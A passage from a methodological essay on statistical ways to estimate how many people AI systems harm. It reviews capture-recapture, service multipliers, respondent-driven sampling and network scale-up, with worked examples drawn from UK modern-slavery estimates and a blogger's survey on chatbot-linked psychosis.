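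Adding more lists does not remove the problem. Five lists give 31 known counts, but the full model has 32 unknowns. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, explain that the data cannot be used to test whatever assumption fills the gap. They also calculate that when some people are moderately more visible than others and about three-quarters of the population is on no list, estimates come out at roughly half the true number, and going from three lists to six hardly helps. The estimates leave out people with no chance of being on any list, such as those who never learn that they were harmed.

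Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. In the table, one more person on all three lists would raise the estimated total to about 4,200, and one fewer would lower it to about 1,800.

### Modern slavery in the UK

When it uses more than two lists, the method is usually called multiple systems estimation. Its best-known recent test is an attempt to count victims of modern slavery, which includes forced labour and sexual exploitation. In *Modern slavery in the UK*, Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015) used lists for 2013 from local authorities, police forces, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies, charities and the public, which contained 2,744 potential victims. The government adopted the resulting estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

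Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list when the police and the National Crime Agency counted as a single source. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, reanalysed this five-list version and showed how much the result depends on the choice of model:

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published: six of the ten pair factors | 11,313 | 9,889–13,063 |
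| All ten pair factors | 11,233 | 6,155–20,761 |
| Nine pair factors and two three-list factors | 5,552 | 4,407–7,485 |

Bales and colleagues had kept only the pair factors that passed a significance test, then calculated the interval as if they had chosen the model in advance. To measure the effect of this, Whitehead and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets in which the true number of unrecorded victims was 8,432. The published procedure gave an average estimate of 12,193, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true number only 39.1 per cent of the time.

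Their other objection is that Bales and colleagues left out all the three-list factors. The model with two of these factors fits the data more closely but is more complicated, and two standard criteria for weighing fit against complexity rank the two models differently. Its interval does not overlap the published one.

Bales and Silverman's side has answered in two ways. One was to defend the method, in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). According to the critics' rejoinder, *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020), Vincent and colleagues argued that a fair simulation would have started from a world in which the four omitted pairs of lists really were unrelated. The critics replied that the method has to work whether or not the pairs are related. This seems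 right, since nobody knows that they are unrelated. One omitted pair was local authorities and the public, whose lists had no one in common, which could easily mean that people on one list were less likely to be on the other.

Silverman and two colleagues also developed an interval that allows for the choice of model, which widens the range to 9,300–14,300. In the one simulation that Whitehead and colleagues cite, such intervals contained the true number 90 per cent of the time. This is an improvement, but the method still assumes there are no three-list factors. Binette and Steorts also found that a very slight change to the significance threshold stretched the interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000.

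The researchers also tested the method on lists whose size was known. Of the 94 people on the local authorities' list, 40 were also on another list. Binette and Steorts used only the records of those 40 to estimate the full 94, then did the same for ten other lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia. Excluding one list with no usable overlap, the four statistical methods they tried gave estimates that were on average about 15 to 40 per cent too low. This is encouraging for such sparse data, but everyone in the test was on at least one list, and people on no list may be quite different.

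Silverman has acknowledged limitations in the original estimate. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, reported that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers. Silverman (2020), in *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, called the estimate "always tentative" and probably conservative, and doubted that repeating it would allow a meaningful comparison. In 2020, the Office for National Statistics advised against repeating the method. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), however, recommended it as the cheapest and least biased option for modern slavery as a whole. That review was written by researchers at Nottingham's Rights Lab, where Silverman did the 2019 reanalysis.

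The range of 10,000 to 13,000 looks much too narrow because it assumes that the four omitted pairs of lists were unrelated. Without that assumption, but still assuming no three-list factors, the range is roughly 6,000 to 21,000.

### Service multipliers

A simpler method needs only one list and a survey. It divides the number of people who received a service by the proportion of affected people who report receiving it. *Sample Size Calculations for Population Size Estimation Studies Using Multiplier Methods* (Fearon, Chabata and colleagues, 2017) describes this calculation. For example, if a clinic treated 400 different people for a certain harm last year, and 8 per cent of the affected people in a survey say they went there, the estimated total is 400 divided by 0.08, or 5,000 people.

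The arithmetic is the same as for two lists, with the survey as the second list. Researchers don't have to match names, because respondents report whether they used the service. The clinic must count people rather than visits, and the survey question must cover the same service and the same period. The survey must also represent all affected people, which depends on how researchers recruit respondents. If they find many respondents through the clinic itself, the 8 per cent will be too high and the total too low. The estimate is also subject to chance. In a simple random sample of 500 affected people, 8 per cent is 40 people, and the 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 3,900 to 7,100.

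Researchers can also create the list themselves. For *Population Size Estimation of Men Who Have Sex with Men in Tbilisi*, outreach workers handed out 500 leather bracelets before a survey, and interviewers then asked respondents whether they had received one. The researchers also counted the users of dating websites and apps such as Grindr, and interviewers asked respondents whether they had used them. A chatbot company could supply a similar count of users who reported a harmful answer in a given month.

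A support group's intake form could also serve as the list. The Human Line Project received 95 usable first-hand accounts. If 2 per cent of people harmed in the same period said they had submitted one, the estimated total would be 4,750. If 1 per cent did, it would be 9,500. In a survey of 300 affected people, a drop from six such answers to three would therefore double the estimate, so a small support group would make a poor multiplier.

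### Using overlapping lists for AI harms

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents or of the people harmed in them. The nearest use of the method is in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. It found that the estimates can fail badly when the logs don't share an exact identifier.

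Public incident databases may look like ready-made lists, but they are poor material. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database, which had 657 incidents in May 2024, with a similar collection called AIAAIC, which had 905. AIAAIC also accepts controversies, and the two organise their records differently, so a researcher would have to decide which entries describe the same event. If loose matching found 400 shared incidents, the estimated total would be about 1,500. If strict matching found 100, it would be about 5,900. (Both overlaps are invented.)

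The OECD's monitor would be no easier to match. It held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor sometimes logs stories that combine several events, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events under one title.

Even with perfect matching, the estimate would be too low because these databases draw on the same news coverage. A widely reported incident is likely to be in all of them and an unreported one in none. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. At best, the estimate would approximate the number of incidents that journalists might have covered.

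The estimate would also count incidents rather than people. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, gives an event one record however many victims it had. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) offers a possible way round this by attaching a number of deaths to each recorded incident and estimating both the missing incidents and the total deaths. Doing the same for AI would require a victim count for each recorded incident and some way of judging whether unrecorded incidents tend to have fewer victims.

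Existing lists of people are no better suited. The Human Line Project removed names before sharing its reports, so nobody can check whether the people in them also appear in hospital records. The hospital searches covered one Danish region and one medical centre in Tennessee, so they would have few if any patients in common, regardless of how many cases both had missed.

Better record-keeping could fix much of this. Hospitals, support groups, complaint bodies and police forces would need to use the same definition of harm and cover the same place and period. They would also need to keep names, or codes derived from names, until a trusted body had matched the records in a secure setting and removed the identifying details.

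Since 2019 the Home Office has merged multiple referrals of the same person in the UK's slavery records into a single record, losing track of which organisations made them. This routine decision made it impossible to estimate unrecorded cases from overlapping lists. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's review recommends keeping every source, which would make the method possible again. An AI reporting system could keep every source from the start, and could also record whether one organisation had sent the person to another.

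The lists would also have to be fairly long. If 3,000 people were harmed, independent lists of 600 and 500 would share about 100 names and give an estimate accurate to within about 16 per cent. Each organisation would therefore need to reach around a fifth of everyone harmed. Whitehead and colleagues also warn that agencies that regularly compare their lists will notice the gaps and start to collaborate. Victims would probably benefit, but the lists would no longer be independent.

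## Recruiting affected people through one another

The multiplier method needs a survey of people who were harmed, but researchers have no list of them to sample from. Respondent-driven sampling avoids the need for a list by paying participants to recruit others in the same position. Heckathorn introduced it in 1997, and it became a standard way to study people who inject drugs, sex workers and other groups at high risk of HIV. By 2010 researchers had used it in more than 120 studies in over 20 countries, according to Goel and Salganik's *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (2010).

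### Seeds, coupons and chains

A typical study runs as follows. The numbers of seeds and coupons come from *Network Model-Assisted Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2011).

1. Researchers choose between 3 and 12 members of the population whom they can already reach. These are the seeds.
2. Each seed answers the survey, which includes a question about their degree. Here that means the number of other members of the population they know and could recruit.
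3. The researchers give each seed two or three numbered coupons to pass on to other members.
4. Anyone who brings in a coupon answers the same survey, receives a payment and gets coupons of their own. The person who recruited them receives a second payment.
5. The process repeats in waves until the sample is large enough.

The coupon numbers record who recruited whom without requiring anyone to name a friend. The limit on coupons stops a few sociable people from filling the sample with their friends, and it makes the chains longer. After enough waves, usually six or more, the sample's makeup should no longer depend much on who the seeds were.

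Recruitment chains often die out before that. In *Respondent-driven sampling and an unusual epidemic*, Malmros, Liljeros and Britton (2014) model recruitment as an epidemic in which joining the study counts as infection. It can keep spreading only if each participant recruits more than one other person on average. Suppose that everyone gets three coupons and that half the people offered one take part. If everyone knows four other members of the population, each recruit can invite three people besides the person who recruited them, and brings in 1.5 on average. If everyone knows only two, each recruit can invite one and brings in 0.5 on average. Recruitment from ten seeds would then stop at a sample of about 30, including the seeds. In a review that Malmros and colleagues cite, 43 per cent of the studies with data on this had used additional seeds.

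Researchers can also send coupons electronically, which helps when people live far apart. *Balancing Theory and Practice in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2019) describes a study that let men who travel internationally choose between paper and electronic coupons. But electronic recruitment still depends on people knowing one another, and Malmros and colleagues note that online studies allowed to continue until recruitment stopped on its own had missed a large part of the population.

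### Weighting by degree

Someone who knows 20 other victims has 20 people who could hand them a coupon, while someone who knows two has only two. A chain therefore picks up too many well-connected people. Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, correct for this by giving each person a weight of one divided by their degree. If d is a person's degree, and y is 1 for people who have some trait and 0 for everyone else, the estimated share with the trait is

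p = Σ(y ÷ d) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ d)

Here is an invented sample of five pupils who appear in fabricated images. The trait is having missed school because of it.

| Pupil | Degree | Missed school | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 10 | No | 0.10 |
| C | 5 | No | 0.20 |
| D | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| E | 20 | No | 0.05 |

Two of the five pupils missed school, a raw share of 40 per cent. Their weights add up to 1.00 out of a total of 1.35, so the weighted share is about 74 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the answers to the degree question. If pupil A had said 1 instead of 2, it would be 81 per cent.

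The formula assumes that respondents report their degree accurately and choose at random whom to recruit. It also assumes that acquaintance is mutual, that the sample is a small part of the population, and that a chain of acquaintances links every member to every other. Volz and Heckathorn thought that isolated members would seldom matter, because in a purely random network where people have five contacts on average, 99 per cent of the population belongs to one connected group. The New York jazz musicians in their example knew 109 others on average, but someone who lost money to a cloned voice may know no other victim.

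Salganik and Heckathorn's *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* gives an earlier estimator that also uses the pattern of recruitment between groups. If acquaintance is mutual, girls have as many ties to boys as boys have to girls. Suppose girls give 20 per cent of their coupons to boys, boys give 40 per cent of theirs to girls, and both have the same average degree. Then there must be twice as many girls as boys.

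*Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010) addresses samples that include much of the population. Nobody can join twice, so a study of a small group soon runs out of its best-connected members, and weighting by degree then overcorrects. Gile's estimator accounts for this and reduces to the plain average once everyone has taken part. It works best when researchers know the population's size.

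### Make-up but not size

None of these estimators gives the number of people harmed. The 74 per cent in the example would be the same whether the area had 50 victims or 5,000. To get a total, researchers usually combine the sample with other data, such as the service counts used in the multiplier method.

Some statisticians have tried to estimate a hidden population's size from the recruitment data. Handcock, Gile and Mar (2012), in *Estimating Hidden Population Size using Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, use the order in which people with different numbers of contacts, or degrees, enter the sample. Well-connected people tend to enter early, and the faster the average degree falls from wave to wave, the smaller the population probably is. The calculation also uses the researchers' prior beliefs about the size. *Hidden population size estimation from respondent-driven sampling* (2015) adds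 the timing of each recruitment and applies the idea to people who inject drugs.

In *Estimating hidden population size from a single respondent-driven sampling survey*, Yauck, Moodie and colleagues (2024) base their estimate on unused coupons. They assume that a participant who passes on only one of three coupons knows just one member who has not yet joined. When these numbers vary too much between participants, the estimated population can be infinite. The assumption also looks wrong for embarrassing harms, since a victim may know six others and not want to raise the subject with any of them.

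### Tests against known populations

Goel and Salganik simulated the method on 85 real networks that earlier researchers had mapped. One linked 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, drug injectors or their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. They ran 10,000 simulated studies on each network, each starting from ten seeds and stopping at 500 participants.

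The estimates were right on average, but single studies were often far off. The usual measure of this variability is the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. The median was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools. With a design effect of 10, a sample of 500 is only as precise as a random sample of 50. An estimated share of 17 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for a random sample of 500. Researchers planning real studies had assumed design effects below 2.5.

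The usual formulas also understated the uncertainty. Their 95 per cent intervals contained the true share in a median of 52 per cent of cases in Colorado Springs and 62 per cent in the schools. This was under favourable conditions, in which the simulated participants recruited at random, never refused and correctly reported how many contacts they had in the network.

Weighting made little difference for most traits, because most had little to do with the number of people someone knew. It helped with unemployment, sex work and drug dealing, which were more closely related to that number. For AI harms that include withdrawal from other people, the weights would probably matter a lot, and so would any errors in them.

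Field tests of respondent-driven sampling are rare because researchers seldom know the true makeup of a hidden population. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) tested the method on a known population of 2,402 male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages, for whom they had near-complete records. They started with ten seeds, offered soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar, and recruited 927 men in 54 days.

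The sample resembled the population fairly well but had too few younger and richer men. Weighting, which was meant to correct such gaps, brought only 31 to 37 per cent of the estimates closer to the true figures, depending on the estimator and sample size. Between 50 and 74 per cent of the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true figure. McCreesh and colleagues concluded that the method is a form of convenience sampling, though possibly a better one than most.

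They also found out why some of the assumptions failed. Men did not recruit at random with respect to age, tribe, wealth, village or sexual activity. Only 30 per cent of recruits were among the contacts their recruiter had listed at his first interview, so either many of the ties were one-way or the men had misjudged whom they knew. About a quarter of those who accepted coupons recruited nobody, even though participants reported knowing 12 other household heads on average. This is a problem for Yauck and colleagues' method, which would count each of those men as having nobody left to invite.

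### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

One group of repairs changes the weights. If pupils hand coupons to girls twice as readily as to boys, girls will be over-represented even after weighting by degree. Under the Volz-Heckathorn formula, a girl and a boy who each know four affected girls and two affected boys both have a weight of 1/6. A correction for this one preference counts each girl they know twice, which gives 10, and doubles that total for the girl because recruiters favour girls. Her weight becomes 1/20 and the boy's 1/10, so his answer counts twice as much as hers.

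*Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several preferences at once, including preferences about age gaps or the closeness of a friendship. Its simulations drew samples of 200 from populations of 1,000 in which about one person in six had an infection. The table gives the typical error in percentage points when people mostly knew others of a similar age.

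| Preference in recruiting | Volz-Heckathorn | Adds contacts' infection status | Also corrects for one preference | Corrects for several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Moderate | 11.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 15.3 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

An error of 15 points is nearly as large as the true figure of about 17 per cent. Asking respondents how many of their contacts have the infection removes half of that error, even before any correction for preference. A study of AI harms could easily ask a similar question, though respondents may not know the answer.

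The full correction needs much more, because researchers have to guess which traits influence recruitment and each respondent has to describe the people they might have invited. Reinoso and colleagues tried it on a survey of 375 Venezuelans in Santiago, Chile. The survey had recorded only how many contacts each person had by gender and by age group, so they had to invent plausible ages for the individual contacts. They also had to adjust inconsistent answers in 48 cases.

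Sepulveda-Peñaloza and Beaudry (2025), in *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling*, account for one-way ties and for people's tendency to know others like themselves. The weights in their method depend on how many people would name the respondent as a contact, which is hard to know. In simulations, a version that estimates this number improved the results under various realistic conditions.

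The other approach takes the choice of recruits away from respondents. In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues, 2026), respondents list their contacts and the researchers pick some at random. The team tested this by telephone with garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, paying 10 taka (about 12 US cents) for each phone number. They called randomly chosen contacts in one arm and, to imitate ordinary recruitment, the contacts respondents felt most comfortable referring in the other.

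They compared the results for men with a survey from 2017. With the better of two methods for calculating uncertainty, the intervals from random selection contained the survey's figure for five of six traits, compared with four for ordinary recruitment. Random selection also had an average error about a fifth smaller, so it probably helped, but the experiment is too small to show how much, and the workforce may have changed in the three years after the survey.

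For women, the referral chains broke off in both arms of the study, because they knew fewer colleagues, had less control over their phones or were afraid of causing trouble. Visokay and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for stigmatised groups, whose members can't reasonably hand over a list of other members. That makes it unsuitable for most victims of fabricated sexual images.

### Sampling places instead of acquaintances

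Time-location sampling suits people who gather in known places, whether or not they know one another. Researchers list the places and times when people meet, choose some of these place-time pairs at random, and interview a random selection of the people who come. They also ask how often each person attends, because someone who comes four times a month has about four times the chance of being selected as someone who comes once, and should count for a quarter as much.

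The place can be online. If a support group holds 20 video meetings a month, researchers could pick five and invite every third person present. On a forum, they could choose random hours and invite some of the people who post then, although this would miss people who only read.

Time-location sampling cannot reach people who stay away from the venues where it recruits. In Fortaleza, Brazil, a respondent-driven sample of men who have sex with men included a much higher share of poorer men than earlier time-location samples. Goel and Salganik report that the researchers there thought the respondent-driven figure was closer to the truth.

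### Do people harmed by AI know one another?

Pupils at one school who appear in fabricated images often know one another, so they could recruit each other into a study. The chain would probably not reach other schools, so a study of many schools would need seeds in each. Visokay and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to weight estimates from separate networks together. It would be easier to use the school's list of pupils to send them all an anonymous questionnaire, which would also measure how many know they were targeted. A recruitment chain cannot measure this.

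A recruitment chain that starts in a support group may stay among its members, because they know one another through the group. In that case, a random sample of the membership list would be simpler and more accurate. Chain recruitment is useful if members know affected people who never joined, which researchers could check first by asking a few dozen members how many such people they know.

The method fails for isolated chatbot users, such as many of those described to the Human Line Project. Someone who knows no other affected user can enter the sample only as a seed, and the formula can't give them a weight because it would divide by zero. Someone who knows one other user might be recruited by chance, and would then count as much as 20 people who each know 20. Isolated users' relatives may be easier to recruit, but a sample of relatives leaves out users who have none. *The graphical structure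 of respondent-driven sampling* (2014) makes the general point that a recruitment chain may be unable to reach some members of a population, however many other members they know.

Rejected job applicants may have many friends who are also looking for work, but they seldom know whether software rejected any of those friends, so they can't tell whom to give a recruitment coupon. Researchers could instead recruit people who applied through a particular hiring website, but that group is so large that an ordinary survey would find its members.

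Couriers suspended by an app's software would be a more promising case. They know they were suspended, many share messaging groups with other couriers, and only the company has a list of those suspended.

### Consent and the risk of exposure

Giving someone a coupon for a study of deepfake victims reveals that the giver knows about the images. The recipient may not have known that anyone had seen them, or even that they existed. She has no chance to consent before she finds out. Among pupils, the coupon may also reach the person who made the images, who is often a classmate.

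When participants earn money for each recruit, they have a reason to press reluctant friends, and people who don't qualify have a reason to turn up. In Uganda, 196 of the 1,141 men who came forward were ineligible, even though the rewards were worth about a dollar. Staff there could check men against household records, but checking that somebody appears in a fabricated sexual image might mean asking to see it, which researchers should never do.

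Some of the fixes increase the risk, because participants who describe their contacts in detail or hand over contacts' phone numbers give researchers information about people who have not agreed to take part. One woman in Bangladesh refused for this reason: "I know other workers, but I don't want to create problems for them." Even without names, a record of who recruited whom could identify people in a small school.

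Researchers can reduce the danger by describing the study in general terms, such as a survey about life online, so that the coupon reveals nothing. They can then ask about specific harms in private. But participants will pass the coupon to friends rather than specifically to other victims, so the study becomes a survey of pupils and needs many more of them to find the same number of victims. A neutral invitation would not be enough for people with delusions about a chatbot, because introducing them to one another could strengthen the delusions. Clinicians would need to be involved before recruitment began.

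## Asking people about the people they know

A recruitment chain cannot reach a chatbot user who knows no other affected user, but that user may have a sister, a flatmate or a colleague who noticed something was wrong. The network scale-up method relies on such people. Researchers ask a random sample of the general public how many harmed people they know, then divide the sum of the answers by the total number of people the respondents know. Respondents don't have to name anyone or say whether they were harmed themselves.

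The method began with the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. As Laga, Bao and Niu recount in *Thirty Years of The Network Scale-up Method* (2020), researchers who were in Mexico soon afterwards wanted to estimate how many people had died. One of them asked people around the city how many of the dead they had known. Others have since used the method to count drug users, sex workers and children who went to hospital after choking.

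### From answers to an estimate

The basic formula is

H = N × Σy ÷ Σd

where H is the number of people affected, N is the size of the whole population, y is the number of affected people each respondent knows, and d is the respondent's degree. In respondent-driven sampling, degree covered only other affected people, but here it covers everyone the respondent knows. Feehan and Salganik (2016), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, give the example of respondents who have 100,000 connections in total, 5,000 of them to people who inject drugs. The estimate is that 5 per cent of the population injects drugs.

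Most people can't say how many people they know, so researchers ask how many they know in several groups whose sizes are on record, such as postal workers, widowers and people called Michael. Suppose these groups make up 200,000 of a country's 10 million people, or 2 per cent, and a respondent knows six of them. If those six are also 2 per cent of everyone the respondent knows, the respondent's degree, meaning the number of people they know, is 300.

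The method suits rare harms because each respondent reports on a hundred or more people. *A sample size heuristic for network scale-up studies* (Josephs, Feehan and Crawford, 2021) gives a formula for the number of respondents needed. Suppose a harm affects 1 person in 10,000, and researchers want an estimate that falls within 20% of the true figure 95% of the time. They would need about 6,400 respondents with 150 contacts each, compared with about 960,000 respondents if they asked people only about themselves. The formula assumes that people come to know one another at random, so a real study would probably need more.

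### A blogger's survey on AI psychosis

*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, uses a rough version of the method. Alexander asked his readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to take part. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7 per cent said that someone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. The survey defined "close" as themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. A few reported more than one case, which brought the total to 77.

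Alexander assumed, without asking, that readers had an average of 50 relatives and co-workers. Adding the 100 friends gives 150 close contacts per reader, or an estimated 623,400 for all 4,156 readers. The 77 cases among them are about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 and took as a yearly rate.

Chance alone could have put the result anywhere from about 1 in 6,600 to 1 in 10,400. Changing the assumptions moves it further:

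| Close contacts per reader | If friends notice every case | If friends notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 150 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 16,200 | 1 in 8,100 |

Alexander checked his method by also asking readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. Assuming 150 contacts each, the answers implied that 0.3 per cent had a twin, against a known rate of 0.4 per cent, and that 1.2 per cent were called Michael, against 1.3 per cent in the United States. Researchers usually work in the other direction, using the known rates to estimate how many contacts people have. Done that way, the Michael answers fit an average of about 138 contacts and the twin answers about 113, which would put AI psychosis at 1 in 7,500 or 1 in 6,100. If readers had really averaged 75 contacts, Alexander would have found only about half the expected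 number of Michaels, so 150 looks like a good guess, at least for that question.

People may count friends differently when asked about AI psychosis than when asked about the name Michael. Laga and colleagues report that people tend to overcount the members of small groups they know and undercount those of large ones. A reader might include a neighbour with a striking chatbot story among their 100 closest friends but leave out a neighbour called Michael. The estimate of 1 in 8,000 would then be too high.

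The checks also don't test for concealment, because men named Michael rarely hide their name from friends. Twins are a slightly better test, since many have told researchers that some people they know are unaware they have a twin. But people have much stronger reasons to hide a delusion. In a survey of about 1,000 people for the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, those who scored higher on a scale of delusional thinking were more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI (a correlation of 0.42).

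A friend can report a case only if they know both that the person became deluded and that a chatbot was involved. If friends learn of 70 per cent of psychotic episodes, and of the chatbot's part in half of those, they can report only 35 per cent of cases. Alexander accepts this limit and says his figure covers psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

### From 77 cases to a yearly rate

Alexander calls the result a yearly incidence because chatbots had been popular for "a year or so". But the question, as he describes it, set no time limit, so the 77 cases are all those readers could remember. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly three years before the post. Spreading the cases evenly over that time would give an incidence of about 1 in 22,000 a year, but they were probably concentrated toward the end, because many more people were using chatbots by 2025. Most of the Vanderbilt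 cases also date from the later part of that study. One year of exposure is a defensible guess, but asking about only the past 12 months would have avoided the need for one.

Another problem is that many of the cases were not new cases of psychosis. Alexander asked readers to describe the people they had in mind, and 66 descriptions were clear enough to sort:

- In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness before using the AI.
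- In another 19, the person had a major risk factor, such as taking drugs that can cause psychosis or being obsessed with conspiracy theories.
- In 16, the person had picked up odd ideas from the AI but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- In 6, the person had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic.
- The other 6 did not really seem psychotic. Some had treated an AI as a romantic partner, for instance.

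Alexander's strict definition includes only the six people with no known risk factor who became fully psychotic. They are a tenth of the 60 who fit the first four descriptions, so he estimated the strict incidence at 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the loose one.

With only six cases, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 280,000. If one reader in 500 had reported a case by mistake, that would have added eight reports, more than the whole strict category. The strict definition also excludes people with a risk factor whom a chatbot may have tipped into psychosis. Including all 19 of them would raise the figure to about 1 in 25,000, although Alexander does not say how many became fully psychotic. But some of the six may have had an earlier diagnosis that their friends didn't know about.

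Alexander offers his numbers as an order-of-magnitude estimate in the absence of any other. The loose figure is useful for that purpose, since it makes it very unlikely that as many as 1 in 100 of readers' friends had a noticeable case. The strict figure depends on second-hand accounts that he sorted himself, and even the clinicians who read the Human Line Project's accounts often disagreed about which ones described delusions.

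### Three classic errors

**Barrier effects.** People do not know a random selection of the population. Doctors know many other doctors, for example, and people in some US states know far more Native Americans than people elsewhere. Respondents who know too many affected people are balanced by those who know too few in a random sample of the whole population, but not in a narrower sample. Laga and colleagues describe a study whose estimate of HIV infection in the United States was unusually high because all its respondents lived in Florida.

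The blog's readers are also a narrow group. Alexander notes that they are more interested in AI than most people, but also richer, better educated and more aware of how chatbots work. He thinks these differences roughly cancel out, and he expects readers' friends and relatives to be more typical than the readers themselves. Both assumptions could be right, but the survey cannot confirm them.

**Transmission error** occurs when respondents don't know that one of their contacts is affected. Researchers correct for it by dividing their estimate by visibility, the share of an affected person's contacts who know that the person is affected. *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction* (Haghdoost, Ahmadi Gohari and colleagues, 2018) lists published values of 76 per cent for heavy drug users in Curitiba, Brazil, 8 per cent for intentional abortions in Iran, and 1.4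 per cent for men who have sex with men in Japan. If the visibility of AI psychosis were also 8 per cent, Alexander's 77 reports would imply a rate of about 1 in 650.

Some published visibility values are doubtful. One Chinese study estimated the visibility of sex workers at 111 per cent, which is impossible for a share. It had used respondents' stated respect for sex workers as a stand-in for what they knew. Visibility also varies between behaviours within a single group. Haghdoost and colleagues compared scale-up estimates for Iranian students with those from a technique that hides each student's answer from the interviewer. The comparison implied a visibility of 48 per cent for drinking alcohol but only 17 per cent for taking methamphetamine. Researchers therefore can't safely apply the visibility figure for one AI harm to another.

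**Unequal degree.** Someone who knows few people can be reported by only a few. If affected people know 75 others on average and everyone else knows 150, the basic formula gives only half the true number of affected people, even when they hide nothing. *The network survival method for estimating adult mortality*, a 2016 study in Rwanda, describes the same problem in counting deaths, since a long illness may leave a person with fewer contacts before they die. The problem matters a great deal for chatbots because many of the Human Line accounts mention isolation.

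The errors multiply. If affected people know half as many people as average, and only half of those contacts are aware of the harm, the formula counts only a quarter of the cases. Correcting for both errors would then raise Alexander's estimate from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 2,000.

### Asking affected people who knows

Feehan and Salganik's generalized estimator replaces the assumptions about degree and visibility with a measurement. Every time a respondent reports an affected person, that person also receives a report, so the number of reports made must equal the number received. If everyone in a city took part and made 1,000 reports, and the average affected person received 20, there would be 50 affected people. The formula is

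H = total reports ÷ average reports received per affected person

Barrier effects, secrecy and small social circles all change the number of reports, but they change both parts of the formula together.

In an invented example, researchers survey a random sample of a country's 10 million adults about chatbot harm, and scaling up the answers gives 60,000 reports of knowing an affected person. The average adult knows 150 others, so the basic formula gives 60,000 ÷ 150, or 400 affected people. The researchers then interview affected people and find that they know only 100 adults on average, 30 of whom are aware of what happened. The generalized formula gives 60,000 ÷ 30, or 2,000.

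Feehan and Salganik ran simulations with a hidden group of 150 people. The basic method gave an average estimate of about 50, and the generalized method gave 150, when half the population was eligible for the survey, respondents reported only half of their contacts in the hidden group, and people tended to know others in their own group. But even the best method they tested for calculating confidence intervals did not work very well on real data.

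Affected people can't easily guess how many others would report them, so interviewers ask them how many people they know in some ordinary group, such as postal workers, and how many of those people know about the harm. Drug counsellors would be a bad choice of group in a study of drug users because they know of far more drug users than most people do. Psychiatrists would be a bad choice in a study of AI psychosis for the same reason.

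One difficulty is that researchers need a sample of the hidden population to estimate its size. The sample can be small but must be representative, and researchers usually recruit it through respondent-driven sampling. Giorgio, Shiferaw and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Social Visibility of Abortions in Uganda and Ethiopia*, used this method with 670 women who had had abortions. Health workers helped to find the first participants, which probably brought in too many women who had used a clinic. One fast-growing recruitment chain in Kampala reached networks of sex workers, and the team had to stop it. Giorgio and colleagues concluded that such problems may have biased their visibility figures.

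A study of chatbot harm would probably do worse. The easiest people to recruit would be members of support groups, who have already told somebody. Their visibility would be higher than average, so dividing by it would make the estimated total too low. Researchers also have to assume that nobody reports a person who was not affected, but the six descriptions of people who did not seem psychotic contradict this.

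Better statistical models can correct some of the errors, but not those caused by secrecy. *Evaluating Aggregated Relational Data Models with Simple Diagnostics* (Laga, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks on whether a scale-up model fits the answers people gave. In a survey of 9,241 people in Ukraine, the checks showed that age, gender, employment and internet access affected which groups people knew, and a researcher could add those traits to the model. But if people everywhere know of only half the cases of a harm among their friends, their answers will be half as large as they should be, and a model with half the true prevalence will fit them perfectly.

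### Online respondents and people offline

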